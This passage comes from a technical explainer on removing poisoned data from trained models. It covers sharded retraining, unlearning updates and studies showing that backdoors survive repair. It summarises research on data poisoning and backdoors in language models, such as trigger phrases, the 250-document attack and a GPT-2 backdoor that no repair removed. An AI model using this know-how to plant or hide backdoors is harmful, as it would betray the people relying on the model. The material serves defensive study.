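1. Divide the training set at random into *S* shards, with each row in only one shard.
2. Divide each shard into *R* slices. Train a model on the first slice, save its parameters, continue training on the first two slices, save again, and so on. Each shard gets its own model, and the models share nothing.
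3. To make a prediction, let all *S* models vote or average their answers.
4. To remove a row, delete it from its shard, return that shard's model to the parameters saved just before the row's slice, and train from there.

With ten shards and a million rows, removing one row means retraining on 99,999 rows instead of 999,999, as cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) illustrates. Slicing saves less, speeding up the removal of one row by at most 1.5 times on average. Slicing also doesn't work for decision trees, which the owner has to rebuild when data changes. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) confirms that sharding alone works for any model.

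Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing 8 rows from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and removing 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories, removing 39 rows was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy, the share of pictures with the right category among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced such losses. With ten shards on a different set of pictures, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point.

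These savings disappear when many rows have to go. A deletion at random misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so the shard escapes all *K* deletions with probability (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ. For 20 shards:

| Rows deleted at random | Chance that a shard escapes | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 95% |
| 100,000 | About 10⁻²²²⁸ | Practically 100% |

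Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in practice. Sharding no longer sped up retraining once the number of deletions exceeded about three times the number of shards. Randomly sharded training would therefore save the shop no time.

### Sharding by month or by vendor

However, a vendor's bad deliveries tend to cluster in time. If the shop trained one model on each month's orders, all of B's false scores would be in two of the twelve shards. The shop could immediately drop the March and April models from the vote, leaving ten models that never used the false scores, and then retrain the two on repaired data, using 200,000 rows instead of 1.2 million. Ordinary updates would also take less computation, since the shop would train one new model each month and retire the oldest.

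Bourtoule and colleagues tested grouping rows by how likely their owners were to request deletion. This reduced the expected amount of retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%.

Monthly shards work only if they are independent of one another. Refusals by the contaminated March and April models would have influenced May's labels, so the May shard would also need repair. Shared encoders and category averages would connect the shards too. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes a fraud-detection ensemble that would not meet this condition, because it trains its members on partly overlapping periods and passes labels predicted by one model into the next period's data.

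Accuracy is the larger concern. At the fraud rates assumed above, each monthly model would learn from 1,800 frauds instead of 21,600. According to lecture slides from Babeș-Bolyai University, SISA does significantly worse on rare classes in medical imaging, however the owner slices the data. Also, only one of the twelve voting models would have been trained on a fraud pattern that first appeared in May. The shop could give recent models more weight, but if it learned the weights from contaminated data, it would have to relearn them.

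Dividing data by time doesn't always reduce accuracy. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) compared time-based ensembles with ordinary retraining on records from large computer systems. For one type of decision tree on Google's data, two ensembles improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 4.5% and 5.7% over the best retraining schedule. For neural networks, the ensembles did no better than a model that was never updated. Dukler and colleagues let shards share a limited amount of information, which recovers much of the accuracy lost to sharding but modestly increases the work needed to remove data.

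Sharding by vendor is less attractive for the shop. One model would be trained only on A's features, another only on B's and a third only on C's. After an incident with B's data, the shop could switch off B's model at once. But no model could learn that a moderately risky phone is more suspicious when it is far from the billing address, because that requires features from both A and B. The shop could get nearly the same protection by keeping one full model and, for each vendor, a spare trained without that vendor's features. With three vendors, the spares would add three ten-minute training runs a month.

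A full retraining run takes ten minutes, so monthly shards would save the shop only about eight minutes, which hardly justifies any loss of accuracy. The method makes more sense for a model that takes days or weeks to train. *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning methods, notes that more shards reduce the computation needed for each removal but leave the owner with more models to train and maintain. The owner also has to choose the shards before training begins. *Unlearning in LLMs* points out that this makes the method impractical for models already trained and in use, for which retraining is often the greatest burden.

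## Repairing a trained model without retraining

Retraining a model is too expensive for some owners, and others no longer have the training data. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) points out that privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep personal data, and that an online system such as a chatbot may never have stored all of it. Retraining also takes time, and the delay does harm when there is no earlier clean version to restore. Cao and Yang needed more than a day to retrain Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript (*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, 2015). The fourth view is that the owner should instead change the existing parameters to the values that retraining would have produced. The owner can calculate those values exactly for some models but only estimate them for others.

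### Subtracting the bad data

Cao and Yang's method works for models that depend on the training data only through a few sums. Suppose a model predicts *y* as a slope θ times a single feature *x*. The slope that fits the data best is

θ = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*².

If Σ*x*² is 100 and Σ*xy* is 200, the slope is 2. Suppose a bad batch contributed 20 to the first sum and −40 to the second. Subtracting the batch's contributions leaves 80 and 240, so the slope becomes 3, exactly what retraining on the other rows would give. The calculation needs only the stored sums and the bad batch, so it takes no longer for a billion rows than for a thousand.

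If the shop used linear regression on its 40 features and a constant, it would need 902 sums, which take about 7 kB. It could keep a separate set of sums for each of B's daily batches and later subtract 51 sets without rereading any orders. Only 42 of the sums involve B's score, so the shop could instead correct only those and keep what it had learned from the other 39 features. This would be equivalent to setting the withdrawn scores to zero, so the model would still need a marker for them.

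Naive Bayes, a classifier that works from counts of how often each feature occurs with each label, is just as easy to repair. Zozzle uses this classifier and also selects its features by counting, so Cao and Yang could update both the feature selection and the classifier, which took 987 milliseconds. This removes the bad data's influence on the choice of features, one of the effects that a search for bad rows misses.

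Other models, such as logistic regression, are trained in many steps, and the sums needed at each step depend on the result of the step before. Cao and Yang repair these models by removing the bad rows and continuing training from the old parameters. If the training problem has only one solution and training continues until the parameters stop changing, the result is the same as retraining. Models with only one solution are therefore an exception to the rule against warm starts. In a detector of malicious PDF files, the repair took an average of 2.4 steps, compared with 42 for retraining, but it saved no noticeable time because the training set had only 65 files.

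For methods that can stop at several different solutions, Cao and Yang accept any result that retraining could have reached. This standard is weaker than exact removal because the bad rows helped to choose the starting point, so they may also have determined which solution the training reached.

Decision trees are harder to repair because removing a few rows can change a split near the top of the tree, and then everything below it. Cao and Yang used an existing technique to update a tree-based spam filter in 21.5 milliseconds instead of 30 minutes. The updated filter agreed with a retrained one on 99.4% of test cases. At that rate, an updated model and a retrained one would disagree on 600 of the shop's orders a month. Researchers have since designed forests of trees that support exact deletion. These forests store statistics for the possible splits at each node, and a deletion rebuilds only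 the branches where the best split has changed. The owner has to choose such a forest before training, and deleting 100,000 of 1.2 million rows would probably mean rebuilding much of it.

### Estimating the result of retraining

Neural networks have no short list of sums to correct. Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters to imitate retraining without certain data. One approach uses the same gradients and Hessian as the influence scores for tracing poison:

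θ_new = θ + *H*⁻¹ Σ *g*(bad row).

The sum of the bad rows' gradients gives the direction in which their loss increases, and the inverse Hessian converts it into a step of about the right length. In the regression example, with half the squared error as the loss, the bad rows' gradient at a slope of 2 is 20 × 2 + 40 = 80. The Hessian of the full training set is 100, so the slope moves by 0.8 to 2.8. The correct slope is 3, so the step is a fifth too short, because the bad rows supplied a fifth of the Hessian. In the version called a Newton step, the owner calculates the Hessian from only the remaining rows. It is then 80, and the slope moves by exactly 1.

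A single Newton step is exact here because the curvature of squared error is the same everywhere. For logistic regression, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so one step gives only an approximation. The formula also assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training had reached that point. A neural network's loss is not convex. Its Hessian is also enormous, with over three trillion entries for a network with 1.8 million parameters, so software has to approximate the calculation.

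Two other methods avoid the Hessian and require less computation. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that increases the loss on the bad data. Continued training takes ordinary training steps on the remaining data. The table shows the slope after each step in the regression example, where the correct slope is 3.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
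| Gradient ascent, step size 0.0125 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 5.81 |
| Continued training, step size 0.005 | 2.40 | 2.64 | 2.78 |

Gradient ascent overshoots the model that training without the bad data would have produced, because the bad data contains no information about where to stop. Continued training moves towards that model but may end before reaching it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text and limits the damage with a stopping rule. It allows at most 50 steps and checks the summaries of 500 clean examples after every ten. If quality has fallen below 95% of the original score, it restores the previous checkpoint. The rule protects ordinary performance but doesn't measure whether the effect of the poison is gone.

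### Repairing one column

A bad feed often spoils one column and leaves the rest of each row sound. Warnecke and colleagues therefore adapt the influence update to replace values instead of deleting rows:

θ_new = θ − *H*⁻¹ [Σ *g*(corrected row) − Σ *g*(original row)].

For the shop, the original rows would contain B's false scores, and the corrected rows would contain B's replacements. The same formula can correct labels. To withdraw a whole feature, Warnecke and colleagues set it to zero in every row, apply the update and then delete that input from the model. They prove that training with the feature set to zero is equivalent to training without it for models that use their inputs only in weighted sums.

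For strictly convex models, the repair can come with a guarantee called certified unlearning. Random noise added during training hides the small difference between the repaired model and a retrained one. The guarantee limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between repair and retraining. In tests, the limit was a factor of about 1.1, plus a small allowance for failure. On four datasets, models with this guarantee were about as accurate as retrained models when up to 60 features changed.

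The guarantee weakens as more rows change, because the bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the number of changed rows. Changing 100 times as many rows makes the bound 10,000 times as large. With 100,000 false scores, the shop would probably need to add so much noise that the model would be useless. It would also gain little by avoiding retraining, since retraining one of the linear models in these tests took less than seven seconds.

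Warnecke and colleagues also tried their updates on neural networks, where no guarantee applies. They trained a text generator on *Alice in Wonderland* with an invented telephone number inserted, and their updates then made the number practically impossible to extract. One round of continued training on corrected text often left the number recoverable, even though the model's general accuracy was excellent.

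They had less success with poisoned labels. In this test, an attacker swapped labels between pairs of classes in a collection of small photographs. Retraining took over 15 minutes, while the updates and continued training took about 10 to 21 seconds. With 2,500 swapped labels, these methods all came close to the original accuracy of 87%. With 10,000, none repaired the model adequately, even though they had the correct label for every swapped label. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that their approach can handle thousands of changed labels but not millions of changed data points.

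### When all the poison is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave every repair method a complete list of the poisoned examples, so any failure came from the repair and not from the search for poison. They tested indiscriminate attacks (also called availability poisoning) and targeted attacks on an image model, and a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney" in a language model. They also introduced Gaussian poison, which is images or text with random noise added. It does no noticeable harm but leaves a measurable trace in the model.

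The image model was ResNet-18, a standard neural network, trained on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the main tests, between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data was poisoned.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight repair methods. Four were gradient ascent, continued training, continued training with random noise in each step, and gradient ascent on the poisoned data combined with ordinary training on the rest. Two changed only the last three layers of the network, either by training them further or by retraining them from scratch. The other two were SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on good data and diverge from them on bad data, and Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the bad data. Each method could use up to 10%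 of the computation of the original training, and some tests allowed only 4%, 6% or 8%.

No method removed every kind of poison. The table shows the image model's accuracy after an indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisoned images, when each repair had the full 10%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before repair | 69.6% |
| Continued training, all layers | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Continued training, last three layers | 63.8% |
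| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |
| Whole model retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance level for ten classes, and both methods that changed only the last layers made the damage worse. SCRUB recovered nearly 15 percentage points in the figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues, although they write that it completely fails against this attack.

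The targeted and backdoor attacks were harder to undo. Continued training kept the image model accurate but did little or nothing to stop the targeted errors. Gradient ascent removed some of them but reduced accuracy by well over 10%. None of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed the backdoor. The evidence on targeted attacks is limited, because the attack worked on only about 30 of the 100 images chosen as targets. Still, as with Warnecke and colleagues' telephone number, the results suggest that good data can restore a model's general performance without removing a specific thing it learned from bad data.

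### Why the poison survives

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary data does, so a repair that uses little compute can't move them all the way back. They tested this with logistic regression on features from an image network. Removing 384 poisoned examples shifted the parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

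The other explanation is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects. Suppose the shop uses a linear model with a feature that equals 1 when B's score is exactly 0.1737 and 0 otherwise, and only the intruder's rows ever contain that score. The feature is 0 in every clean row, so clean rows have no effect on its weight. More training on clean data won't correct that weight unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights a little at each step. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem because it discards the old weight. In a linear regression on artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the clean data's gradients were nearly perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison.

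Both explanations were tested only on linear models, which are much simpler than the networks that resisted repair. The second explanation also can't account for all the failures, because gradient ascent and SCRUB use the poisoned examples. Those methods can determine from the examples which direction to change the model's weights, but not reliably how far.

### A learned repair

*Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the parameters that retraining would produce. The method draws a thousand small samples from the training data, trains a model on each, then deletes some rows and retrains. From these examples, the network learns to predict the retrained parameters using the original parameters and summaries of the two sets of data. Each repair is then a single quick calculation. Removing one row from a logistic regression on 11 million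 rows was 422,500 times as fast as retraining, not counting the preparation.

As Zhang and colleagues added contaminated points, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 50%, and their repair brought it back to 100%. But the data was artificial, with two classes that a straight line could separate, and the method was given every bad point. The attack was also the crude kind that lowers accuracy on everything, and continued training largely repaired that kind of damage in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues also repaired a ResNet-18 in about half a second, but in that test they removed ordinary images.

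The repair network can itself be contaminated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the deleted data's influence may have to be removed from it too, but calculate that a single row is unlikely to have affected it much. But about 83 of every 1,000 rows in the shop's June training set are bad, so practically every sample used to train the repair network would contain some of B's false scores. The shop would have to prepare the network again from clean data, which could easily take longer than the ten minutes it needs to retrain the fraud model.

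### Checking a repair

For strictly convex models, the owner can check the repair without a retrained model for comparison by calculating the gradient of the loss over the corrected training set at the repaired parameters. According to Warnecke and colleagues, this gradient is zero only if the parameters are the ones that retraining would produce. In the regression example, the gradient is −16 at the estimate of 2.8 and 0 at the true answer of 3. If the gradient isn't zero, the owner can continue training until it is.

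No such check exists for neural networks, and it is easy to choose a test that proves too little. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers on language models use "unlearning" for several things, including making a model refuse questions or give a chosen replacement answer. They would reserve the word for making a model match one retrained without a precisely defined set of data. By that standard, DebugLM's refusals are not unlearning. The distinction matters for poisoned data because an attacker rarely wants the model to repeat the poisoned examples, and a model could refuse every question about them and still respond to the trigger.

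The usual test for deleted data also misses surviving poison. A membership inference attack estimates whether a model was trained on a given example, often by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Most of the repaired models in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study passed a standard version of this test, but the Gaussian poison showed that poison remained. The researchers had kept a copy of the noise they added to each image, so they could measure whether the model's gradients still lined up with it. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of fresh noise, this gradient test flagged 2.8% of the noise used in training, both before repair and after continued training. Continued training with added noise reduced this to 1.5%.

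A buyer could use the same idea by adding small amounts of recorded noise to some rows from each vendor before training. If traces of the noise remained after a later repair, the buyer would know the repair had failed. Finding no traces would be weaker evidence that the repair had worked, since harmful poison may be harder to remove than noise. The test would also be much weaker on the shop's 40 features than on images made up of 3,072 numbers.

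Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the repaired model with a reference model that never used the bad data. They suggest substitutes for this reference, since an owner who could retrain to get a perfect one wouldn't need the repair. One is the last checkpoint from before the bad data arrived. Another is to train a small model with the bad data, repair it and compare it with a small model trained without that data. The comparison should include the behaviour the attacker wanted, such as how often a known trigger works. Yoon and colleagues also advise training both the repaired model and the reference a little further on harmless data, because behaviour that a repair has only hidden may come back.

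A repaired model can be expected to differ somewhat from the reference, just as two clean training runs differ from each other. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) finds that repaired and retrained models can remain distinguishable even when all the data was clean. People who request deletions also need to be checked, because Pawelczyk and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers exploited the deletion procedure itself.

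The choice of repair depends mostly on the type of model:

| Model | Safest repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, naive Bayes | Subtract the bad data from the stored sums | Recompute the sums from corrected data |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | Continue training on corrected data until the parameters settle | The gradient over that data is zero |
| Trees designed for deletion | Use the built-in deletion | Rebuild a few trees and compare |
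| Ordinary trees, small neural networks | Retrain | The usual tests for a new model |
| Large neural networks | Retrain from the last clean checkpoint, with approximate repair only as a stopgap | A clean reference model, known triggers and further training |

If poison has lowered a large network's accuracy on all cases and no clean version is available, a short period of continued training may restore most of the performance while the company prepares to retrain. If the poison could be a backdoor, the company should assume the backdoor is still there and limit what the model is allowed to do.

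## What happens when only part of the poisoned data is known

Retraining and repair both start from a list of the bad rows, and so far the shop's list has been complete. The identified fraction α is the share of the bad rows that are on the list, and it is 1 if B's dates are right. If the tampering actually began on 15 February, the training set contains another 30,000 false scores, and α is 100,000 / 130,000, or about 77%. In practice the shop can't calculate α, because it doesn't know how many bad rows it has missed.

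### Retraining with some poison left in

Goel and colleagues measured how well five methods work as α rises from 10% to 100%. They used two similar collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the second of which has 100 classes. To plant a backdoor, they whitened a few pixels in the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the total, and labelled those images class zero. In a separate test, they swapped labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The cat and dog test needed 5,000 wrong labels, 10% of the training set, to show a clear effect.

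Each method received a random sample of the manipulated images. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested three of the methods: continued training, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening. A fourth, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate a network with random parameters on the known bad images and to reproduce its own earlier answers on the rest. The fifth was retraining from scratch without the known bad images.

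| Method | Backdoor | Swapped labels | Change in ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 backdoor test | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No gain below 80% identified | Improves steadily with α | +0.75 points | 50 minutes |
| Continued training | Poor until most is identified | Needs a large share identified | +0.97 | 11 minutes |
| SCRUB | Poor until most is identified | Needs a large share identified | +0.69 | 17 minutes |
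| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 | 33 minutes |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Works at 10% identified | No gain | −8.94 | 2 minutes |

Identifying 80% of the poison leaves 100 poisoned images among 49,600. When more than 100 remained, retraining did not weaken the backdoor. Retraining still removed the identified images exactly, but it wasn't a rollback, because the new model learned the same trigger from the poisoned images that were missed.

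Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why the two manipulations behave differently. Images with a trigger all share a pattern and a label, so a few of them are enough to teach the model to give that label to every image with the trigger. Randomly mislabelled images have no common pattern, so the model has to memorise them one by one, and each one left behind does little harm beyond itself. Label swaps between two classes fall in between.

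Goel and colleagues found one exception, in a set of tissue scans labeled only as cancerous or not. SCRUB removed a backdoor from a model trained on those scans with much less of the poison identified, because when there are only two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one leaves only the right one. This wouldn't help the shop, even though its model also has two labels. B's intruder falsified scores and left the labels alone, so SCRUB would push the model away from correct answers.

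### Repairs that work from a sample

Selective Synaptic Dampening succeeded against the backdoor because it does no further training, so the undiscovered poison has no chance to teach the trigger again. It calculates how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter, once on the known bad rows (*I*_bad) and once on the whole training set (*I*_all). If *I*_bad is more than a chosen multiple of *I*_all, it shrinks the parameter:

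θ_new = θ × *I*_all / *I*_bad.

With a threshold of 10, a parameter that scores 50 on the bad rows and 0.1 overall is well over the limit. Its value falls to a five-hundredth, from 2 to 0.004, say. (A further setting can make the shrinking stronger or weaker.)

This method works if the harm is concentrated in a few parameters. Goel and colleagues found ratios as high as 800 for the backdoor, but none above 200 for the swapped labels, whose effect was spread through the network. The method also shrank parameters that the model needed for other things, which explains the loss of about 9 points on CIFAR-10. The loss on CIFAR-100 was 3.25 points.

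Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) reduced this damage in *Potion* with two changes. They suspected that many parameters looked important to the poison only because the estimate of their general importance was wrongly close to zero, so they chose an estimate that produces fewer extreme values. They also automated the choice of threshold. Potion shrinks few parameters at first and more at each attempt, until the model gives the attacker's label to a fifth as many of the known poisoned images as it did at the start.

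Across Goel and colleagues' tests, Potion restored 93.7% of the correct answers on images with the trigger, relative to a model never trained on poisoned data. Selective Synaptic Dampening restored 83.4% and retraining 40.7%. Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for Selective Synaptic Dampening. Given a single poisoned image, Potion restored about 68%.

In those tests, at most 2% of the data was poisoned. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, tested Potion at higher rates, giving it new images with the trigger instead of the original poisoned images. With 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy stayed at 98.4%. With 10% poisoned, it fell to 10.5%, about the same as random guessing. B's false scores are in 8.3% of the shop's rows, which is close to the 10% rate at which Potion failed.

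Their own method needs none of the original bad data, so it can work even when α is zero. The owner makes new examples of the suspected corruption, trains the model on them briefly to make the fault worse, and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the parameters. This nearly eliminated the backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models, assuming that the defender knows the trigger but has none of the training data. For both approaches, someone must first work out what the attacker did. If B discovered that the intruder had used the value 0.1737, the shop could easily make such examples, but until then it would have to guess what to put in them.

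REM is meant for owners who don't know what kind of corruption they have. It adds spare neurons to the network and removes the known bad examples' influence from the original neurons. It then trains on all the data, sending the known bad examples through one shared set of spare neurons. Those neurons tend to learn the undiscovered bad examples too, and the owner deletes the spare neurons after training. Averaged over three kinds of corruption and every α (the share of bad examples that is known) from 10% to 100%, the repaired model gave the right answer on 81% of the corrupted images, against 54% after retraining and 49% after Potion.

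*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RELOAD, a method designed to let companies delete personal data at once and repair the model afterwards. RELOAD saves the gradient of the loss over the full training set when training ends. Subtracting the gradient over the remaining data gives the gradient over the deleted data, so the owner no longer needs to keep that data. RELOAD uses this gradient to take one step away from the deleted data, resets the parameters most closely tied to it, and trains on the rest. On CIFAR-10, it removed a backdoor planted with 100 poisoned images when only 10% of them had been identified, though another unlearning method, Bad Teacher, did better on CIFAR-100. RELOAD may do less well against a larger attack, because its final training step includes any poison that hasn't been identified.

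All of this evidence on partial lists comes from image classifiers. A complete list wouldn't guarantee success either, as Pawelczyk and colleagues showed.

### How little poison is enough

A high α can still leave enough poison to do harm, because a backdoor depends more on the number of bad examples than on their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the study Anand cites, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when given 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

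The number of bad examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text only slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch to German.

Suppose an attacker plants *N* bad examples and the model can tolerate at most *k*. The owner then needs

α ≥ 1 − *k*/*N*.

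If an attacker planted 10,000 documents like these, finding 97.5% of them would leave 250, enough for a working backdoor. The owner would have to find 99% to get down to 100. The required share rises with the size of the attack. If the shop's model could also tolerate 100 bad rows, the shop would have to find 99.9% of B's 100,000 false scores. Nobody has measured *k* for a fraud model, and Alparslan's single-row attacks suggest that it is zero for some models and targets.

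A small spot check can miss many false scores at this scale. Suppose the shop withdraws the 100,000 scores in B's notice, has a rival vendor check 1,000 of the remaining 620,000 at random, and finds none false. By a standard rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 1,000 are false, which could mean as many as 1,860 false scores. To lower that limit to 100, it would have to check about 18,600 scores and again find none false.

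### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data to a training set doesn't always weaken the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, still answered in English. But when they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and no other prompts. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

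Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task, continuing a list, with a trigger, the name. Trained on these alone, the model links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

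*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *n*_c)),

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *a* and *c* are constants. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 0.03. Adding the 100,000 clean lists raises this to 0.76.

A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The trained network classified nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of patched digits from the unpoisoned classes. After the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%. The clean data had spread the existing backdoor to new classes.

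A partial clean-up could therefore make the problem worse. In another test, a model trained on 30,000 lists produced no German when all the lists were poisoned, but 58.7% German when 30% were. An owner who found 70% of the poison in the first set and replaced it with clean lists would have activated the backdoor. The shop is unlikely to have this problem, because over 90% of its rows are already free of false scores. When the clean data was held constant, removing poisoned lists weakened the effect, although about 500 were still enough to produce it. Training a trial model on one suspect delivery may therefore not reveal what that delivery does when combined with the rest of the training data.

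In most of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two small language models on poisoned data they had designed, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Data that several vendors deliver in a common format could be that similar. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies the source before mixing data, though they haven't tested this. The shop can still keep its provenance stamps if it stores them in columns the model never reads.

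### A wide or a narrow deletion

A buyer can raise α by using known poison to find more. For example, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deliberately train a model to learn the backdoor, then use that model to pick out poisoned examples. A buyer with batch numbers can also, more crudely, withdraw everything the vendor delivered over a generous period.

Suppose again that the tampering began on 15 February, without B's knowledge. The shop could withdraw B's scores for any of these periods:

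| Scores withdrawn | Number | False scores left | α | Genuine scores lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 20 April, as B reported | 100,000 | 30,000 | 77% | 0 |
| 1 February to 30 April | 180,000 | 0 | 100% | 50,000 |
| 1 January to 31 May | 300,000 | 0 | 100% | 170,000 |
| The whole year | 720,000 | 0 | 100% | 590,000 |

The shop loses about 2,000 genuine scores, or 0.3% of the year's total, for each extra day it includes. Missing a bad day leaves about 2,000 false scores in the data, 20 times as many poisoned examples as remained when Goel and colleagues had identified 80%. It is therefore sensible to include too many days rather than too few, especially since the shop can replace the scores with a marker and keep the rest of each order.

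The shop can measure how much accuracy a wider deletion would lose by training one model for each period and comparing them on May's orders, as it would to choose between deletion and blanking. If B's scores add little accuracy, the shop may as well drop all of them until B has finished its investigation. The comparison can't show whether a backdoor remains. While February is in doubt, the shop should also restore the 1 February model instead of the one from 1 March.

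B's notice also differs from the samples in the experiments, which Goel and colleagues assumed were drawn at random from all the bad examples. The scores that B missed would all come from the first two weeks, when the intruder may have been trying out a different trigger. Potion could then remove the trigger used in March but leave the one used in February, whereas a wide deletion removes both.

A wide deletion is much harder to carry out when the vendor supplies the labels or entire rows. A security company that gets all of its malware labels from one vendor can't withdraw a year of them and still train a detector. For a large language model, deleting the data may be easy, but the retraining that has to follow is expensive. Model owners in either situation have more use for Potion or REM, at least as a stopgap.

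It also fails if the false data entered the pipeline by another route. Deleting every score stamped with B's name would not remove the filled-in medians, hand-typed lists and model-made labels that the false scores had already influenced. The shop can look for these in its own lineage graph, but it can't do the same for its other vendors. If C calculates its regional fraud index partly from B's device-risk scores, the shop could delete B's entire feed, believe that α is 1, and keep training on the intruder's numbers under C's name.

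## What is lost when vendors supply aggregated or derived data

Derived data, such as averages, indices, scores or model outputs, is data that a vendor has computed from other data. The shop's stamp on C's regional fraud index records nothing earlier than the delivery, so it doesn't identify the reports and scores that C combined to make the index. A forward trace from B's tampering therefore misses any of B's scores inside the index.

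The shop's list could miss more affected rows than it includes. Suppose C averages B's scores for each region over the past 90 days. The false scores from 20 April would stay in the index until 18 July. Every order has a region, including the 40% without a score from B, so the false scores would influence the index values of all 300,000 orders from March, April and May, three times the 100,000 rows on the shop's list. Cutting off B's feed on 10 June would not protect live orders either, because C would still be delivering numbers based on the false scores.

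### Correcting averages, medians and ranks

Suppose instead that C's index is the average severity rating of a region's fraud reports, on a scale from 0 to 20. One region has ten reports and an index of 5.0, so its ratings add up to 50. C then discovers that one report was false. If C reveals that its rating was 14, the shop can correct the index itself:

(50 − 14) / 9 = 4.0.

This takes both the number of reports and the false rating.

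| What C reveals | Clean average |
|---|---|
| Ten reports, false rating of 14 | 4.0 |
| False rating of 14, but not the number of reports | 2.75 if there were five, 4.0 if ten, 4.91 if a hundred |
| Ten reports, but not the false rating | Anywhere from 3.3 to 5.6 |
| Neither | Unknown |

If the report was genuine but an intruder had raised its rating from 5 to 14, the shop would also need the true rating, and the corrected index would be 41 / 10 = 4.1. Rounding adds further error, because an index that C rounds to 5.0 could be anything from 4.95 to 5.05. With ten reports this hardly matters, but with 1,000 the total could be off by 50, more than the false rating itself.

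For a median, even the count and the false value are not enough. Here are two possible sets of ratings:

- 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 14
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 14

Two sets of ten ratings, each containing a 14, can both have an average of 5.0 and a median of 5. Removing the 14 lowers both averages to 4.0, but the first median falls to 4 while the second stays at 5. A shop that receives only the average and median can't tell which corrected median is right without the other nine ratings.

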